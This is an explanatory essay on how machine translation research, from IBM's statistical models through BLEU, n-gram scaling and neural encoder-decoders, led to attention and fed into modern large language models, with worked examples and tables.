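| the green witch arrived late yesterday | 5/6 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0.85 | 64 |
| the green witch arrived late last year | 6/7 | 5/6 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 1 | 81 |
| the green sorceress came late last night | 5/7 | 3/6 | 1/5 | 0/4 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row the proportions multiply to 1/3, whose fourth root is 0.76, and the penalty for being a word short reduces this to 0.64. The second version gets the date badly wrong but scores 81. The third is a good translation but scores 0 because no sequence of four words matches. In practice, researchers add up the counts over a whole test set before calculating the proportions, so one paraphrase cannot bring the total to zero. Some of the unfairness averages out, but a system whose wording differs from the reference translator's still loses points.

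Even so, BLEU made translation a good testbed. Governments and publishers employ translators for their own purposes, and researchers can train a system on some of the resulting sentence pairs and test it on others, using the human translations as the answer key. Parsing researchers, by contrast, had to wait for linguists to annotate sentences by hand. With BLEU, a team could try a change and know within hours whether it had helped. From 2003, Franz Och's minimum error rate training let a program adjust a system's settings to raise the score directly. Translation also produces free text of any length, so it could show improvements in a network's ability to read and write long sequences that a task with one-word answers would miss.

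From 2006 WMT's organisers combined these advantages. They gave every team the same sentence pairs, at first largely from the European Parliament, and the same unseen test sentences, and they published automatic scores beside human judgements. In the same year a team at a Johns Hopkins University summer workshop set out to build Moses, an open-source translation system that Schwartz describes as the standard for the kind of statistical translation then in use. A newcomer could therefore get the data, the test, the score and a strong system to beat for free. This helps explain why the young deep-learning researchers in Koehn's story chose translation to show that their methods worked.

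Sim, Smith and Smith (2012), in *Discovering Factions in the Computational Linguistics Community*, fitted a statistical model to the sentences in which the 500 most cited authors in the ACL archive cited one another. The model divided these authors into 26 groups. One group, which Sim and colleagues labelled "evaluation", had 17 members, including Salim Roukos, one of BLEU's inventors. The words that most distinguished citations of this group were "automatic" and "bleu".

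Pramanick, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Analysis of Paradigm Shifts in NLP Research*, seem to disagree about the importance of metrics. They applied causal discovery, which infers causes from patterns in observed data, to the ACL archive. They concluded that tasks and methods were the primary drivers of research, followed by datasets, and that metrics had minimal impact. Their result concerns what makes research topics rise and change across the whole field, so BLEU could have mattered in a way it does not capture, by making an existing task easier to work on. But the finding makes it harder to argue that BLEU created the interest in translation. IBM's researchers had worked on statistical translation for more than a decade before they needed a better way to score the results.

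### Counting papers

Mohammad (2019), in *The State of NLP Literature*, counted the words in the titles of 44,896 papers in the ACL archive. *Analyzing the State of Computer Science Research with the DBLP Discovery Dataset* (2022) summarises the results and reports that "machine translation" was the most common two-word phrase. Its share of titles peaked in 1996 and then fell substantially, but stayed well above that of other phrases. "Statistical machine translation" rose in the early 2000s and declined as "neural machine translation" replaced it. Translation also accounted for a larger share of titles in the 1980s, when the field was smaller and covered fewer subjects.

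*The ACL OCL Corpus* (2023) classes seven of the fifteen papers most cited within the archive as translation research, though a program assigned the subjects. *Exploring the Landscape of Natural Language Processing Research* (2023) reports that most papers in the field concern either translation or language models. It found that translation research grew modestly over the previous twenty years, while work on language models began to grow rapidly only in 2018. Because that majority combines the two subjects, it does not show that translation alone ever accounted for half of the field's papers in this period.

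Mohammad warns that title counts are an imperfect measure of attention. A paper on a general method may mention translation in its title only because translation was the test case, and a paper that changed translation may not have the word in its title. In *Analyzing the Dynamics of Research by Extracting Key Aspects of Scientific Papers*, Gupta and Manning (2011) tried to measure influence instead, using the titles and abstracts of 15,016 papers published between 1965 and 2009. Their program picked out phrases describing each paper's main contribution, its techniques and the problem it addressed. A research community gained influence whenever its phrases later appeared as techniques in another community's papers. A later paper counted for half as much if it did not cite the earlier one.

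Speech recognition had the highest influence score, 1.35, followed by probability theory with 1.31. Bilingual word alignment, which matches the words in a sentence to those in its translation, scored 1.2. Phrase-based statistical translation was growing fast but scored only 0.82, so popularity no longer matched influence. Word alignment was the most influential community in 2009, but mainly because other translation researchers were using its methods.

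These scores are rough. When Gupta and Manning checked the program against abstracts labelled by hand, only about 30 percent of the words it marked as techniques were correct. A community also gets credit for passing on a technique it had borrowed. Two of the phrases that added most to word alignment's score, "hidden markov" and "expectation maximization", are also at the top of the list for speech recognition, where researchers had used them earlier.

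Citations have a similar weakness, because authors cite papers for many reasons. Radev and Abu-Jbara (2012) labelled about 2,000 sentences that cited other papers in the ACL archive and found that only 30 percent were favourable and most were neutral. A widely used tool can also collect many citations within one field and few outside it. *The ACL OCL Corpus* gives Moses and minimum error rate training as examples. Both were central to statistical translation, but neither was influential outside computational linguistics.

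Mohammad's list of the most cited papers of the 2010s suggests why translation's share of the literature is a poor guide to its contribution. As of June 2019, four of the top twenty were about translation, including the 2014 encoder-decoder paper by Cho et al., a 2015 paper on attention by Luong et al., and the paper by Sennrich et al. on subword tokens. Most of the others concern word vectors, sentence classification or opinions in text. The archive also omits some of the papers that matter most to the dispute. The attention paper by Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio and the Transformer paper appeared at machine learning conferences, and OpenAI released the first GPT paper on its own website.

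## Next-word prediction: from speech recognition to translation

Developers train LLMs to predict the next word. Although translation accounts for a large share of the literature, people had built statistical predictors of English before anyone used one to translate. Claude Shannon predicted text to measure information, and a group at IBM did so to recognise speech and correct typing.

### Shannon's guessing experiment

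Shannon worked at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, and in 1948 defined the entropy of a language. This is the average number of binary digits, or bits, per letter in the most efficient code. If all 26 letters were equally common and independent of one another, English would need 4.7 bits per letter. Some letters are more common than others, which lowers the figure to 4.14. Letters also depend on their neighbours, so knowing the previous letter lowers the average to 3.56 bits, and knowing the previous two lowers it to about 3.3.

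These figures came from published tables of letters, pairs and triples, and Shannon had no tables for longer sequences. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he therefore used people as predictors, since anyone who speaks a language knows a great deal about its statistics without having to count. A subject guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time and learned the correct letter after each wrong guess. In a passage that began "The room was not very light", the subject missed the first three letters of "room", then got the "m", and guessed 89 of 129 letters and spaces correctly overall. Most mistakes fell at the start of a word or syllable.

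In a larger test, Shannon varied how much of the preceding text the subject knew. With no context, the best guess is a space, which is right 18 percent of the time. The subject's first guess was right 47 percent of the time with three letters of context and 80 percent of the time with 100 letters. Shannon estimated from these results that English has an entropy of roughly one bit per letter when a reader can use about 100 letters of context.

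Shannon also showed that a good predictor can compress text. Suppose the subject had an identical twin who would make the same guesses. A sender could transmit only the letters that the subject missed, with a dash for each correct guess, and the twin could fill in the rest. Shannon described a communication system of this kind, with a predictor at each end.

LLM developers score their models in nearly the same way, by averaging the number of bits that each word costs.

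H = −(1/T) × [log₂ P(w₁) + log₂ P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log₂ P(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})]

A word to which the model gave a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a loss of 10 bits. Pretraining minimizes H, which is the same as maximizing the probability of the whole text.

### Speech recognition at IBM

In 1972 IBM was forming a speech recognition group under two information theorists, Frederick Jelinek and Lalit Bahl. They treated speech as a message that had passed through a noisy channel, a setting from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. The speaker has a string of words W in mind, but the computer receives only the sound A. It looks for the string that maximises the product

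P(A | W) × P(W)

P(A | W) is the probability that someone saying W would produce the sound A. P(W) is the probability that the speaker would want to say W, and Jelinek defined a language model as the mechanism that supplies this number. "Two tickets" and "too tickets" sound the same, so P(A | W) is about the same for both, but P(W) is far higher for "two tickets".

The chain rule splits P(W) into next-word probabilities, each of which depends on the word's history, meaning all the words before it. Almost every long history is unique, so no collection of text can show how often a given word follows it. Jelinek therefore sorted histories into classes and treated all histories in a class alike. A trigram model, for example, puts all histories that end in the same two words into one class.

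The group then needed text to count, but little of it was machine-readable. *Oh, yes, everything's right on schedule, Fred* (Brown and Mercer, 2013), a talk to translation researchers by two former members, describes the search. Robert Mercer joined the group in 1972 and Peter Brown in the early 1980s. Both left in 1993 for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, which they were running at the time of the talk. The group's first goal was natural English with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. IBM's manuals used too many different words, as did the Voice of America's broadcasts in supposedly Basic English. Typists then copied out about a million words of children's books, which also used too many. Finally the group obtained patents on lasers and extracted 1.5 million words of sentences that stayed within this vocabulary. Even 1,000 words can form a billion three-word sequences, or trigrams, so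 most of them could not have occurred in this collection.

Later the group dropped the limit and gathered whatever it could get. It acquired 20 million words from the Associated Press, 60 million from a publisher of Braille books, and about 100 million from depositions in the US government's antitrust case against IBM. John Cocke, a computer scientist at IBM, judged how broad a collection was by checking it for words such as "hacksaw" and "pickle", and only the depositions passed. LLM developers now collect web pages in much the same way. IBM's texts were produced for other purposes, and the group could use them without labeling.

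Many computational linguists outside IBM did not see how next-word prediction could be useful. In *Remembering Fred Jelinek* (Chelba, 2010), a collection of colleagues' memories, Bob Moore describes hearing Jelinek at a workshop in 1984. Moore understood only the idea of estimating a word's probability from the few words before it. Moore had been trained in formal grammars and was sure that this "could not possibly be useful". By 2010, Moore was using the statistical approach too and thought it dominated computational linguistics.

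### The Canadian Hansard

On a plane in the 1980s, Cocke learned from another passenger that the Canadian parliament kept its proceedings, known as Hansard, on computer in both English and French. The IBM group acquired the data and used the English half to train its language models for speech recognition and typing correction. When a colleague tested the typing corrector by hitting keys at random, it produced "Politics costs Canada more than bear hunting."

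The group got round to the French half in 1987 or 1988, while Jelinek was on holiday. They matched the English and French sentences by length, then used words that often occurred in matched sentences to estimate which words translated which. Brown and Mercer recall that Jelinek came back as excited as they were and insisted that they publish. The formula was the one from speech recognition, with a French sentence f in place of the sound and an English sentence e in place of the speaker's words. The system looks for the e that maximises

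P(f | e) × P(e)

It treats the French sentence as a garbled English one, much as Weaver had suggested treating a Chinese book as English written in code. P(f | e) is the translation model, which needs parallel text, and P(e) is the language model. The table combines them for the phrase "la maison bleue", using made-up probabilities.

| Candidate | Translation model | Language model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
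| the blue house | 0.02 | 1 in a million | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| the house blue | 0.03 | 1 in a billion | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The translation model gives a slightly higher probability to "the house blue", which keeps the French word order. The language model gives that phrase only a thousandth of the probability of "the blue house", so the normal English phrase has a combined score almost 700 times higher. The language model corrects the word order without any information about French. It could be trained on the depositions and the newswire as well as on Hansard, so the English text the group had spent years collecting for speech recognition was useful for translation from the start.

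The group developed five increasingly detailed translation models. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008), in a patent application for a later system at Google, describe Model 3 as using four kinds of probability. The first is the probability that an English word translates as a particular French word, such as "hello" as "bonjour". The second is the probability that an English word produces a given number of French words. The third is for position, such as the probability that the fifth English word ends up as the third French word. The fourth allows for French words with no English counterpart.

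Estimating these probabilities would be easy if someone had marked which word goes with which in every sentence pair, but nobody had, and working out the links requires the probabilities. The group used an existing method, the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which improves the estimates of the links and the probabilities in turn. If the only data are "the house" with "la maison" and "the flower" with "la fleur", the program for Model 1, which ignores word order, starts by making all three French words equally likely as translations of each English word. It then divides the credit for each French word among the English words in its pair in proportion to the current probabilities, adds up the credit, and uses the totals to recalculate the probabilities.

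| Round | "the" gives "la" | "the" gives "maison" | "house" gives "la" | "house" gives "maison" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

"La" occurs in both pairs, so the procedure soon attributes it mostly to "the". This makes "the" a weaker explanation of "maison", which the procedure increasingly attributes to "house". Repeated over a large parliamentary record, the procedure produces a bilingual dictionary with probabilities and an alignment of the words in each pair, which was a forerunner of attention. Of the five models, only Model 1 guarantees that the procedure will find the best solution, so the group used results from simpler models as starting values for the more detailed ones.

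In 1988, an anonymous reviewer of the group's first paper wrote that by 1950 everyone had recognised Weaver's statistical approach as mistaken, and added, "The crude force of computers is not science." The conference accepted the paper anyway.

When the computational linguist Dan Jurafsky asked in 2013 why a speech group had turned to translation, Mercer answered, "Probably because of the Hansards data." Mercer thought paired text was great for studying meaning, because one could treat the French as the meaning of the English without worrying about what meaning really is. Mercer also wanted someone to translate 100 million words of English commands into a formal language, so that the same methods could learn what commands mean. Brown added that if the data had been in Japanese, the group would have worked on Japanese, with much less success.

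Brown and Mercer were recalling events from 25 years earlier, and they played some of their stories for laughs. But they had worked on both problems, so they had little reason to favour speech recognition when saying which came first. Their account fits Li's chronology, which puts speech recognition first, better than it fits the University of Edinburgh essay's. At IBM, next-word prediction had served speech recognition for about 15 years before anyone tried it on translation. Even Balashov, who derives the landmark steps towards generative AI from translation, writes that developers do not train LLMs on any translation-related objective. The IBM history shows that the objective they do use, next-word prediction, came to translation from speech recognition.

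### Two trillion words

Brown and Mercer expected language models to improve by using a longer history more cleverly. Their group at IBM had used decision trees, which apply a series of tests to the preceding words, to build a model with a 20-word window. Training it took about a year of computing time, and it clearly beat a trigram model of about the same size. After they left, translation researchers mostly kept short windows and counted word sequences in far more text.

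An n-gram model estimates the probability of a word by dividing one count by another, using counts of n-grams, or sequences of n consecutive tokens. Google went furthest in scaling up these models. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) split the counting among many computers to train models on up to 2 trillion tokens, producing tables of up to 300 billion n-grams.

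P(house | the blue) = count("the blue house") / count("the blue")

This fails for sequences that never occur in the training text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words there are 10²⁵ possible five-word sequences, so even 2 trillion tokens cover only a tiny fraction. Researchers already had careful methods of setting aside some probability for unseen sequences, the most popular being Kneser-Ney smoothing. But these methods took a lot of computation at this scale. Heafield, Pouzyrevsky and colleagues report in *Scalable Modified Kneser-Ney Language Model Estimation* that Google needed 400 machines for two days to apply Kneser-Ney smoothing to 31 billion words.

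The team's alternative, which it called Stupid Backoff, took less computation. To score "house" after "walked into the blue", the program first looks for the five-word sequence in its table. If the sequence is missing, the program drops the first word and looks for "into the blue house", and if that is missing too, for "the blue house". If "the blue" occurs 10,000 times and "the blue house" 300 times, the ratio is 0.03. The program multiplies this ratio by a fixed penalty for each word dropped. With an illustrative penalty of 0.4 and two words dropped, the score is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.03, or 0.0048.

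The scores for all possible next words do not add up to 1, so they are not probabilities. Brants and colleagues presented this as an advantage in their patent application, because it saves the work of making the scores add up to 1. It also means that the largest model of the period, which Saphra and colleagues call an LLM in an important sense, was not strictly a language model. Its scores were still good enough to rank candidate translations, which was all the translation system needed.

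Brants and Xu (2009), in *Distributed Language Models*, report that the nearly constant gain from each doubling of the text, which Och had shown in 2005, held even at 2 trillion tokens. Going from one trillion words to two therefore helped about as much as going from one billion to two. Outside Google, the gains were modest. In 2013 Heafield and colleagues added a model trained on 126 billion tokens to a strong system whose English text came to 7 billion. BLEU rose by 0.8 points in each of three language pairs, such as from 32.6 to 33.4 for French to English. The added model used about 18 times as much text, or just over four doublings, so each doubling gained roughly 0.2 points. Buck (2014) gained between 0.5 and 1.4 points with 975 billion tokens. *Reranking Machine Translation Hypotheses With Structured and Web-based Language Models*, a 2007 study, reports a gain of up to 1.6 points from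 combining web text with models of grammar.

These gains were small, but they were often larger than the gains researchers got from new ideas. Philip Resnik, a computational linguist who had been an intern in the IBM group in 1991, chaired the discussion after Brown and Mercer's talk. He called it "awfully depressing" to spend a year on an interesting idea and then find that doubling the language model's training data raised BLEU by more. Franz Och confirmed in the same discussion that Google's system used plain 5-grams, and Brown replied, "That's really the crude force of computers."

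Parallel text was still more useful where researchers could get it, but monolingual text was plentiful. Turchi (2012) found that the translation model contributed about 30 percent more than the language model to the gain from extra training data.

According to *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, a 2001 study, language models also helped with speech recognition, reading printed and handwritten text, and spelling correction. Any of these uses could have justified a bigger table of counts. Google built a large model for voice search in about 2013, using 230 billion words, but it was roughly an eighth of the size of the earlier translation model. Google may have scaled up for translation first because it had a translation product to improve and could use BLEU to measure whether more text had helped.

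Saphra and colleagues write that large commercial systems dominated the rankings for translation into English for several years, until an academic group with modest hardware won convincingly in 2013. They credit the win to KenLM, open-source software to which Heafield and colleagues contributed their method for building language models. The software built a model from 126 billion tokens of text on one machine in 2.8 days.

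Translation research also moved away from the training objective that LLMs use. Systems combined weighted scores from the translation model and the language model. Bob Moore recalled in the 2013 discussion that researchers first set these weights to maximise probability, until Och's minimum error rate training led them to maximise BLEU instead. Och's method could adjust only a few tens of weights, and Moore thought this was one reason the richer models that Brown and Mercer favoured had not caught on in translation. LLM pretraining returned to maximising probability, and it adjusts billions of weights.

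### Neural language models before 2014

An n-gram table treats words as unrelated symbols. Each occurrence of "the cat is walking" raises the count for that sequence but not for "the dog is walking". In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a neural language model that could learn about both sentences from seeing only one.

Gundersen explains that the model stored a vector for each word in its vocabulary. To predict the next word, it passed the vectors of the last few words through a neural network, which returned a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Training adjusted the network and the vectors together to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Words with similar uses, such as "cat" and "dog", ended up with similar vectors. Because a small change in the vectors changes the probabilities only a little, training on a sentence about a cat also made the same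 sentence about a dog more probable.

Gundersen sees no conceptual difference between this training method and the one developers use for the largest models today. Bengio and colleagues were working on next-word prediction itself, trying to overcome the shortage of data that had limited n-gram models. Their method is the closest ancestor of LLM pretraining described so far, and it did not come directly from work on translation.

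Few people used neural language models for the next decade, because training was slow. Andriy Mnih and Yee Whye Teh wrote in 2012 that neural models predicted better than n-grams but were far less common, with training times "measured in weeks even for moderately-sized datasets". Holger Schwenk was one of the few who put neural models to practical use, first in speech recognition and then in translation. In translation, a conventional system produced a list of candidates for each sentence, and the neural model helped to re-rank them. Schwenk (2008) gained over 2 BLEU points against a strong baseline. Heafield and colleagues later gained less from 18 times as much text, although they used a different system and a different test.

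Tomas Mikolov and colleagues applied a recurrent neural network to speech recognition in 2010. The network reads one word at a time and updates a summary of everything it has read, so it isn't limited to a fixed number of preceding words. They doubted that there had been "any significant progress in language modeling over simple N-gram models", and wrote that people rarely used the more advanced techniques in practice.

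*One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (2013) gave researchers a common test for such models. It compared them by perplexity, which is 2^H, where H is in bits per word. A model with a perplexity of 50 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words. The table shows the results for three sizes of recurrent network, each combined with a model that used features of up to nine consecutive words.

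| Units in the recurrent network | Training time on 24 processors | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 60 hours | 58.3 |
| 512 | 120 hours | 54.5 |
| 1,024 | 240 hours | 51.3 |

Each doubling of the network reduced perplexity by about 6 percent and doubled the training time. The study still described n-gram models as entrenched and cited the work of scaling up any new method as a significant barrier to replacing them.

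## Sequence-to-sequence models and attention

Until about 2013, neural networks had a minor role in translation systems, scoring phrases or re-ranking candidates that a conventional system had produced. *Neural Machine Translation* (2017), a textbook chapter, describes neural methods spreading from one component to another until some researchers abandoned the statistical approach. In 2013 and 2014 those researchers built networks that mapped a whole sentence directly to its translation. Their work brought the encoder-decoder and attention into general use. Almost every LLM uses attention, so this work is the best evidence for the view that LLMs grew out of machine translation.

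### One vector for a whole sentence

The usual neural networks of the time needed inputs and outputs of a fixed size. This works for photographs, which can be scaled to a standard number of pixels, but a sentence can have any length, and its translation may differ from it in length and word order. In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder turns the source sentence into a vector c, a list of perhaps 1,000 numbers, and the decoder predicts the translation one word at a time from c and the words already written. The formula for learning from sentence pairs still applies, with c in place of the source sentence. The decoder gets no other information about the source, so whatever the encoder leaves out of c is lost.

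Kalchbrenner and Blunsom (2013), in *Recurrent Continuous Translation Models*, built an early encoder-decoder model at Oxford. Their encoder merged the vectors of neighbouring words, then kept merging the results until a single vector remained. Their decoder was a recurrent language model of the kind Mikolov and colleagues had applied to speech recognition, with the sentence vector added at every word. They trained the model on only about 145,000 pairs of English and French sentences and measured its perplexity on human translations. The table gives their results on news text from 2009.

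| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Recurrent language model with no access to the source | 178 |
| Improved version of IBM's Model 2 | 153 |
| Encoder-decoder with one vector for the sentence | 143 |
| Encoder-decoder with vectors for parts of the sentence | 86 |

The single vector helped less than a complete summary of the source might be expected to. Kalchbrenner and Blunsom pointed out that it affected every word of the translation equally, although each word depends more on some parts of the source than on others. Their better model kept a vector for each four-word stretch of the source and used these to compute a separate vector for each position in the translation. However, the match between positions depended on the lengths of the two sentences, not on their words. For their BLEU scores, Kalchbrenner and Blunsom only re-ranked candidate translations from a conventional system, and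 they roughly equalled its score.

A group in Montreal used a recurrent network as the encoder too. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, also gave the network a new kind of unit to help it retain information over many words. Each unit updates its value h as it reads word t:

h_t = z × h_{t−1} + (1 − z) × h̃_t

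Here h̃_t is a proposed new value and z is a number between 0 and 1, which the network recalculates at each word. If z is 0.9, the unit keeps nine tenths of its old value. Cho and colleagues got no meaningful results without such gates. They based the design on the LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had published in 1997 to help networks learn from long sequences. The Montreal network scored phrase pairs inside Moses, the open-source statistical system, rather than translating on its own. It raised Moses's BLEU score on WMT's 2014 English-to-French test from 33.30 to 33.87, and adding a neural language model brought the score to 34.64.

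Neither group was the first to use this general design. The Montreal researchers cited a 1997 paper by Mikel Forcada and Ramón Ñeco on translating with neural networks and a 2011 encoder-decoder by Richard Socher and colleagues. Most of the early work was on translation, but the 2011 model reconstructed a sentence in its own language.

### Long sentences

In September 2014 the Montreal group tested its network as a translator on its own, without help from Moses. *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014) reports a BLEU score of 13.92 for the network, against 33.30 for Moses. The gap was smaller for sentences of 10 to 20 words, at 20.99 against 32.00. The network's score fell rapidly as sentences grew longer, whereas Moses tended to do better on longer ones.

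One English test sentence was about balancing a state's duty to give "adequate access" to licensed marijuana with a ban on cannabis businesses near schools and playgrounds. The network's French translation was about balancing the rights of the child within the limits of a blood-collection company. It was grammatical but had lost most of the content. Cho and colleagues suggested that a fixed-length vector lacked the capacity for a long sentence, so the network kept some topics and lost others. Their evidence was not quite conclusive, because they had trained the network only on sentences of up to 30 words.

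Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), a group at Google, reached a different result in the same month in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*. They also encoded the sentence as a single vector, but theirs had 8,000 numbers. Their encoder and decoder were four-layer LSTMs with 384 million parameters in total, and training took about ten days on eight graphics processors. The change that helped most was feeding in the source sentence backwards, which raised BLEU from 25.9 to 30.6. The encoder then read the first English word last, just before the decoder wrote the first French word, so the network could learn the connection between them more easily.

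An ensemble of five such networks scored 34.81 and beat the Moses baseline. Sutskever and colleagues describe this as the first time a purely neural system had beaten a phrase-based one by a sizeable margin on a large translation task. To their surprise, the networks also did well on long sentences. A fixed vector could therefore work if it was big enough and the training was arranged well, but attention handled long sentences with less computation.

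### How attention works

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, replaced the encoder's single summary of the sentence with a vector for each source word. Their encoder has two recurrent networks, one of which reads the sentence forwards and the other backwards. The program joins the two networks' hidden states at word j into a vector h_j, which depends on the whole sentence but mostly on the words around j. It keeps all of these vectors until the translation is finished.

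Before the decoder produces word i, a small network scores each source word by comparing the decoder's current state, s_{i−1}, with the vector for that word.

e_ij = v · tanh(W s_{i−1} + U h_j)

W and U are tables of learned numbers that convert the two vectors into a common form, and tanh squeezes each entry of the converted vectors' sum into the range from −1 to 1. Multiplying each entry of the result by the matching entry of the learned vector v and adding the products gives the score. A high score means that source word j is relevant to the next word of the translation.

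The softmax function turns the scores into weights. It raises e, about 2.72, to the power of each score and divides by the total.

α_ij = exp(e_ij) / [exp(e_i1) + exp(e_i2) + … + exp(e_in)]

The weights are positive and add up to 1. They depend only on the differences between scores, and each additional point in a word's score multiplies its weight by 2.72 relative to the others. Finally, the program averages the source vectors using these weights.

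c_i = α_i1 h_1 + α_i2 h_2 + … + α_in h_n

At each step, the decoder uses a different vector c_i, instead of the fixed vector c, to update its state and predict the next word. The program then calculates new scores for the word after that.

Suppose a network is translating "the blue house" into French and has written "la". The table shows made-up vectors of two numbers, with scores for the next two words, "maison" and "bleue".

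| Source word | Vector | Score for "maison" | Weight | Score for "bleue" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| blue | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.67 |
| house | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.24 |

For "maison", the powers of e are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which add up to 11.11, so the weight on "house" is 7.39/11.11, or 0.67. The average vector is (0.71, 0.29), close to the vector for "house". At the next step the scores for "blue" and "house" swap, and the average becomes (0.29, 0.71), close to the vector for "blue". The decoder can therefore produce the words in French order while the source vectors stay in English order.

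The training data doesn't need to mark which source word matters at each step. Because the weights change smoothly with the scores, the training program can calculate how a small change in each score would have affected the probability of the correct French word, and it adjusts W, U and v accordingly, along with the rest of the network. If the network picked only the highest-scoring word, a small change in a score would usually change nothing, so the calculation wouldn't show how to adjust the scores. In 2015 Thang Luong and colleagues tried simpler scores, including the dot product of the two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries). The Transformer uses a version of the dot product.

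### The results on English to French

Bahdanau and colleagues compared their network with the earlier Montreal design on the same 348 million words of parallel text. They trained each design twice, once on sentences of up to 30 words and once on sentences of up to 50. Both used a vocabulary of the 30,000 most common words in each language and replaced all other words with an "unknown" symbol. The second column of scores covers only the test sentences with no unknown words.

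| System | BLEU, all sentences | BLEU, no unknown words |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector, up to 30 words | 13.93 | 24.19 |
| Attention, up to 30 words | 21.50 | 31.44 |
| Fixed vector, up to 50 words | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| Attention, up to 50 words | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| Attention, up to 50 words, trained longer | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Moses | 33.30 | 35.63 |

Attention added between 7 and 9 points in every comparison, roughly ten times what Heafield and colleagues had gained the year before from a much larger language model. The attention network trained on sentences of up to 30 words even beat the fixed-vector network trained on sentences of up to 50. The fixed-vector networks' scores fell sharply on long sentences, while the better of the two attention networks showed no loss at 50 words or more.

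One test sentence defined an admitting privilege as a doctor's right to admit patients, based on the doctor's "status as a health care worker at a hospital". The fixed-vector network translated the first half correctly and then ended with "based on his state of health". The attention network translated the whole sentence correctly.

The longest-trained attention network beat Moses only on sentences without unknown words. On the full test, Moses led by almost five points because it did not have to discard rare words. But Moses had also used another 418 million words of monolingual French that the neural network did not use. The network's result was impressive for a design only months old.

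The comparison between the two neural designs is also imperfect, because the attention network had a second, backward encoder. The extra encoder could explain part of the overall gain, but it is much less likely to explain the results on long sentences, because a fixed-size summary stays the same size when a second network contributes to it. Attention was also at a disadvantage, because the 50-word networks trained for about the same time, but the attention network was slower and completed fewer than half as many updates.

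Sutskever and colleagues' table allows a rough comparison between attention and model size. A single reversed LSTM scored 30.59 on the full test, two points more than the best attention network, but it also had fewer unknown words because its French vocabulary held 80,000 words. From the overall scores alone, a reader in 2014 could reasonably have expected larger fixed vectors to work better than attention.

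### Alignment and Bahdanau's account

Attention is closely related to word alignment in statistical translation. IBM's models divided the credit for each French word among the English words in the paired sentence, and attention similarly divides a weight of 1 among the source words for each word of the translation. Bahdanau and colleagues call their scoring network an "alignment model" and describe α_ij as the probability that target word i is a translation of source word j. Their plots of the weights for test sentences show that the network correctly matched "European Economic Area" with "zone économique européenne", whose words come in the reverse order.

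IBM's Model 1 computes its weights only from which words the sentences contain, and uses them to build a bilingual dictionary. In the 2014 network, the weights depend on each word's context and on what the decoder has written so far, and they determine which information reaches the decoder. Bahdanau and colleagues argue that spreading the weight over several words is an advantage in itself. In translating "the man" as "l'homme", a strict alignment links "the" to "l'", but the choice between "le", "la", "les" and "l'" depends on the word after "the", and a weighted average can include both words.

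The year before, Kalchbrenner and Blunsom had presented their model as one that did not use alignments. So neural translation researchers dropped alignment, a central idea of statistical translation, and brought it back in a softer form about a year later. This would fit the translation account well if the earlier alignment models had given Bahdanau the idea.

Bahdanau gives a slightly different account in an email that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published in December 2024. Bahdanau was assigned to the translation project as an intern in Yoshua Bengio's laboratory in Montreal, and doubted that a sequence of words could fit into a vector. His first idea for avoiding the problem was to have two cursors, one moving through the source and one through the translation, and to sum over all the paths they could take. Cho recognised this as equivalent to an existing model by Alex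 Graves, and it was too much work for the five weeks left of the internship. Bahdanau then made the cursors move in step, which worked to some extent but seemed inelegant.

Bahdanau then thought of letting the decoder learn where to put the cursor. He says the idea came partly from translation exercises in English lessons at school, which involved looking back and forth between the two texts. A softmax followed by a weighted average worked on the first attempt. Bengio suggested the word "attention" late in the writing of the paper. Cho gives a consistent account in SuperDataScience's *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI, with Prof. Kyunghyun Cho*. He says Bahdanau arrived one morning and described the mechanism step by step on paper, and Cho sensed at once that it would work. Cho had no background in translation either, and took it up at Bengio's suggestion.

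These are memories from about ten years later, and both people have a stake in the story. But Bahdanau could have claimed more credit in his email. He calls attention a nearly obvious idea that others would soon have found, and says that researchers were only waiting for graphics processors fast enough to make such work worthwhile. In both accounts the problem arose in a translation project, and neither mentions IBM's alignment models as a source. The school translation exercises suggested what a solution might look like.

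### Rivals from other tasks

Graves, whose model Cho had recognised, has the best rival claim to inventing attention. In *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013), he trained a network to turn typed text into handwriting. Each stroke depends on which letter the network has reached, and one letter takes many strokes. The network places several bell-shaped curves over the text and averages the letters, using the heights of the curves as weights. This weighted average is learned and differentiable throughout, and Graves published it 13 months before the Montreal paper.

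Graves's curves could only move forwards through the text. Bahdanau and colleagues discuss his paper and call this restriction a severe limitation for translation, which often has to jump to a distant word, as from English to German. Sutskever and colleagues, writing at the time, credited Graves with introducing differentiable attention and called the Montreal version "an elegant variant". They competed with the Montreal group but had no obvious reason to favour Graves. It is unclear from Bahdanau's email whether the handwriting paper had any influence, because Bahdanau thinks the group may have read it after Cho's remark about the cursors. The two inventions were probably not completely independent.

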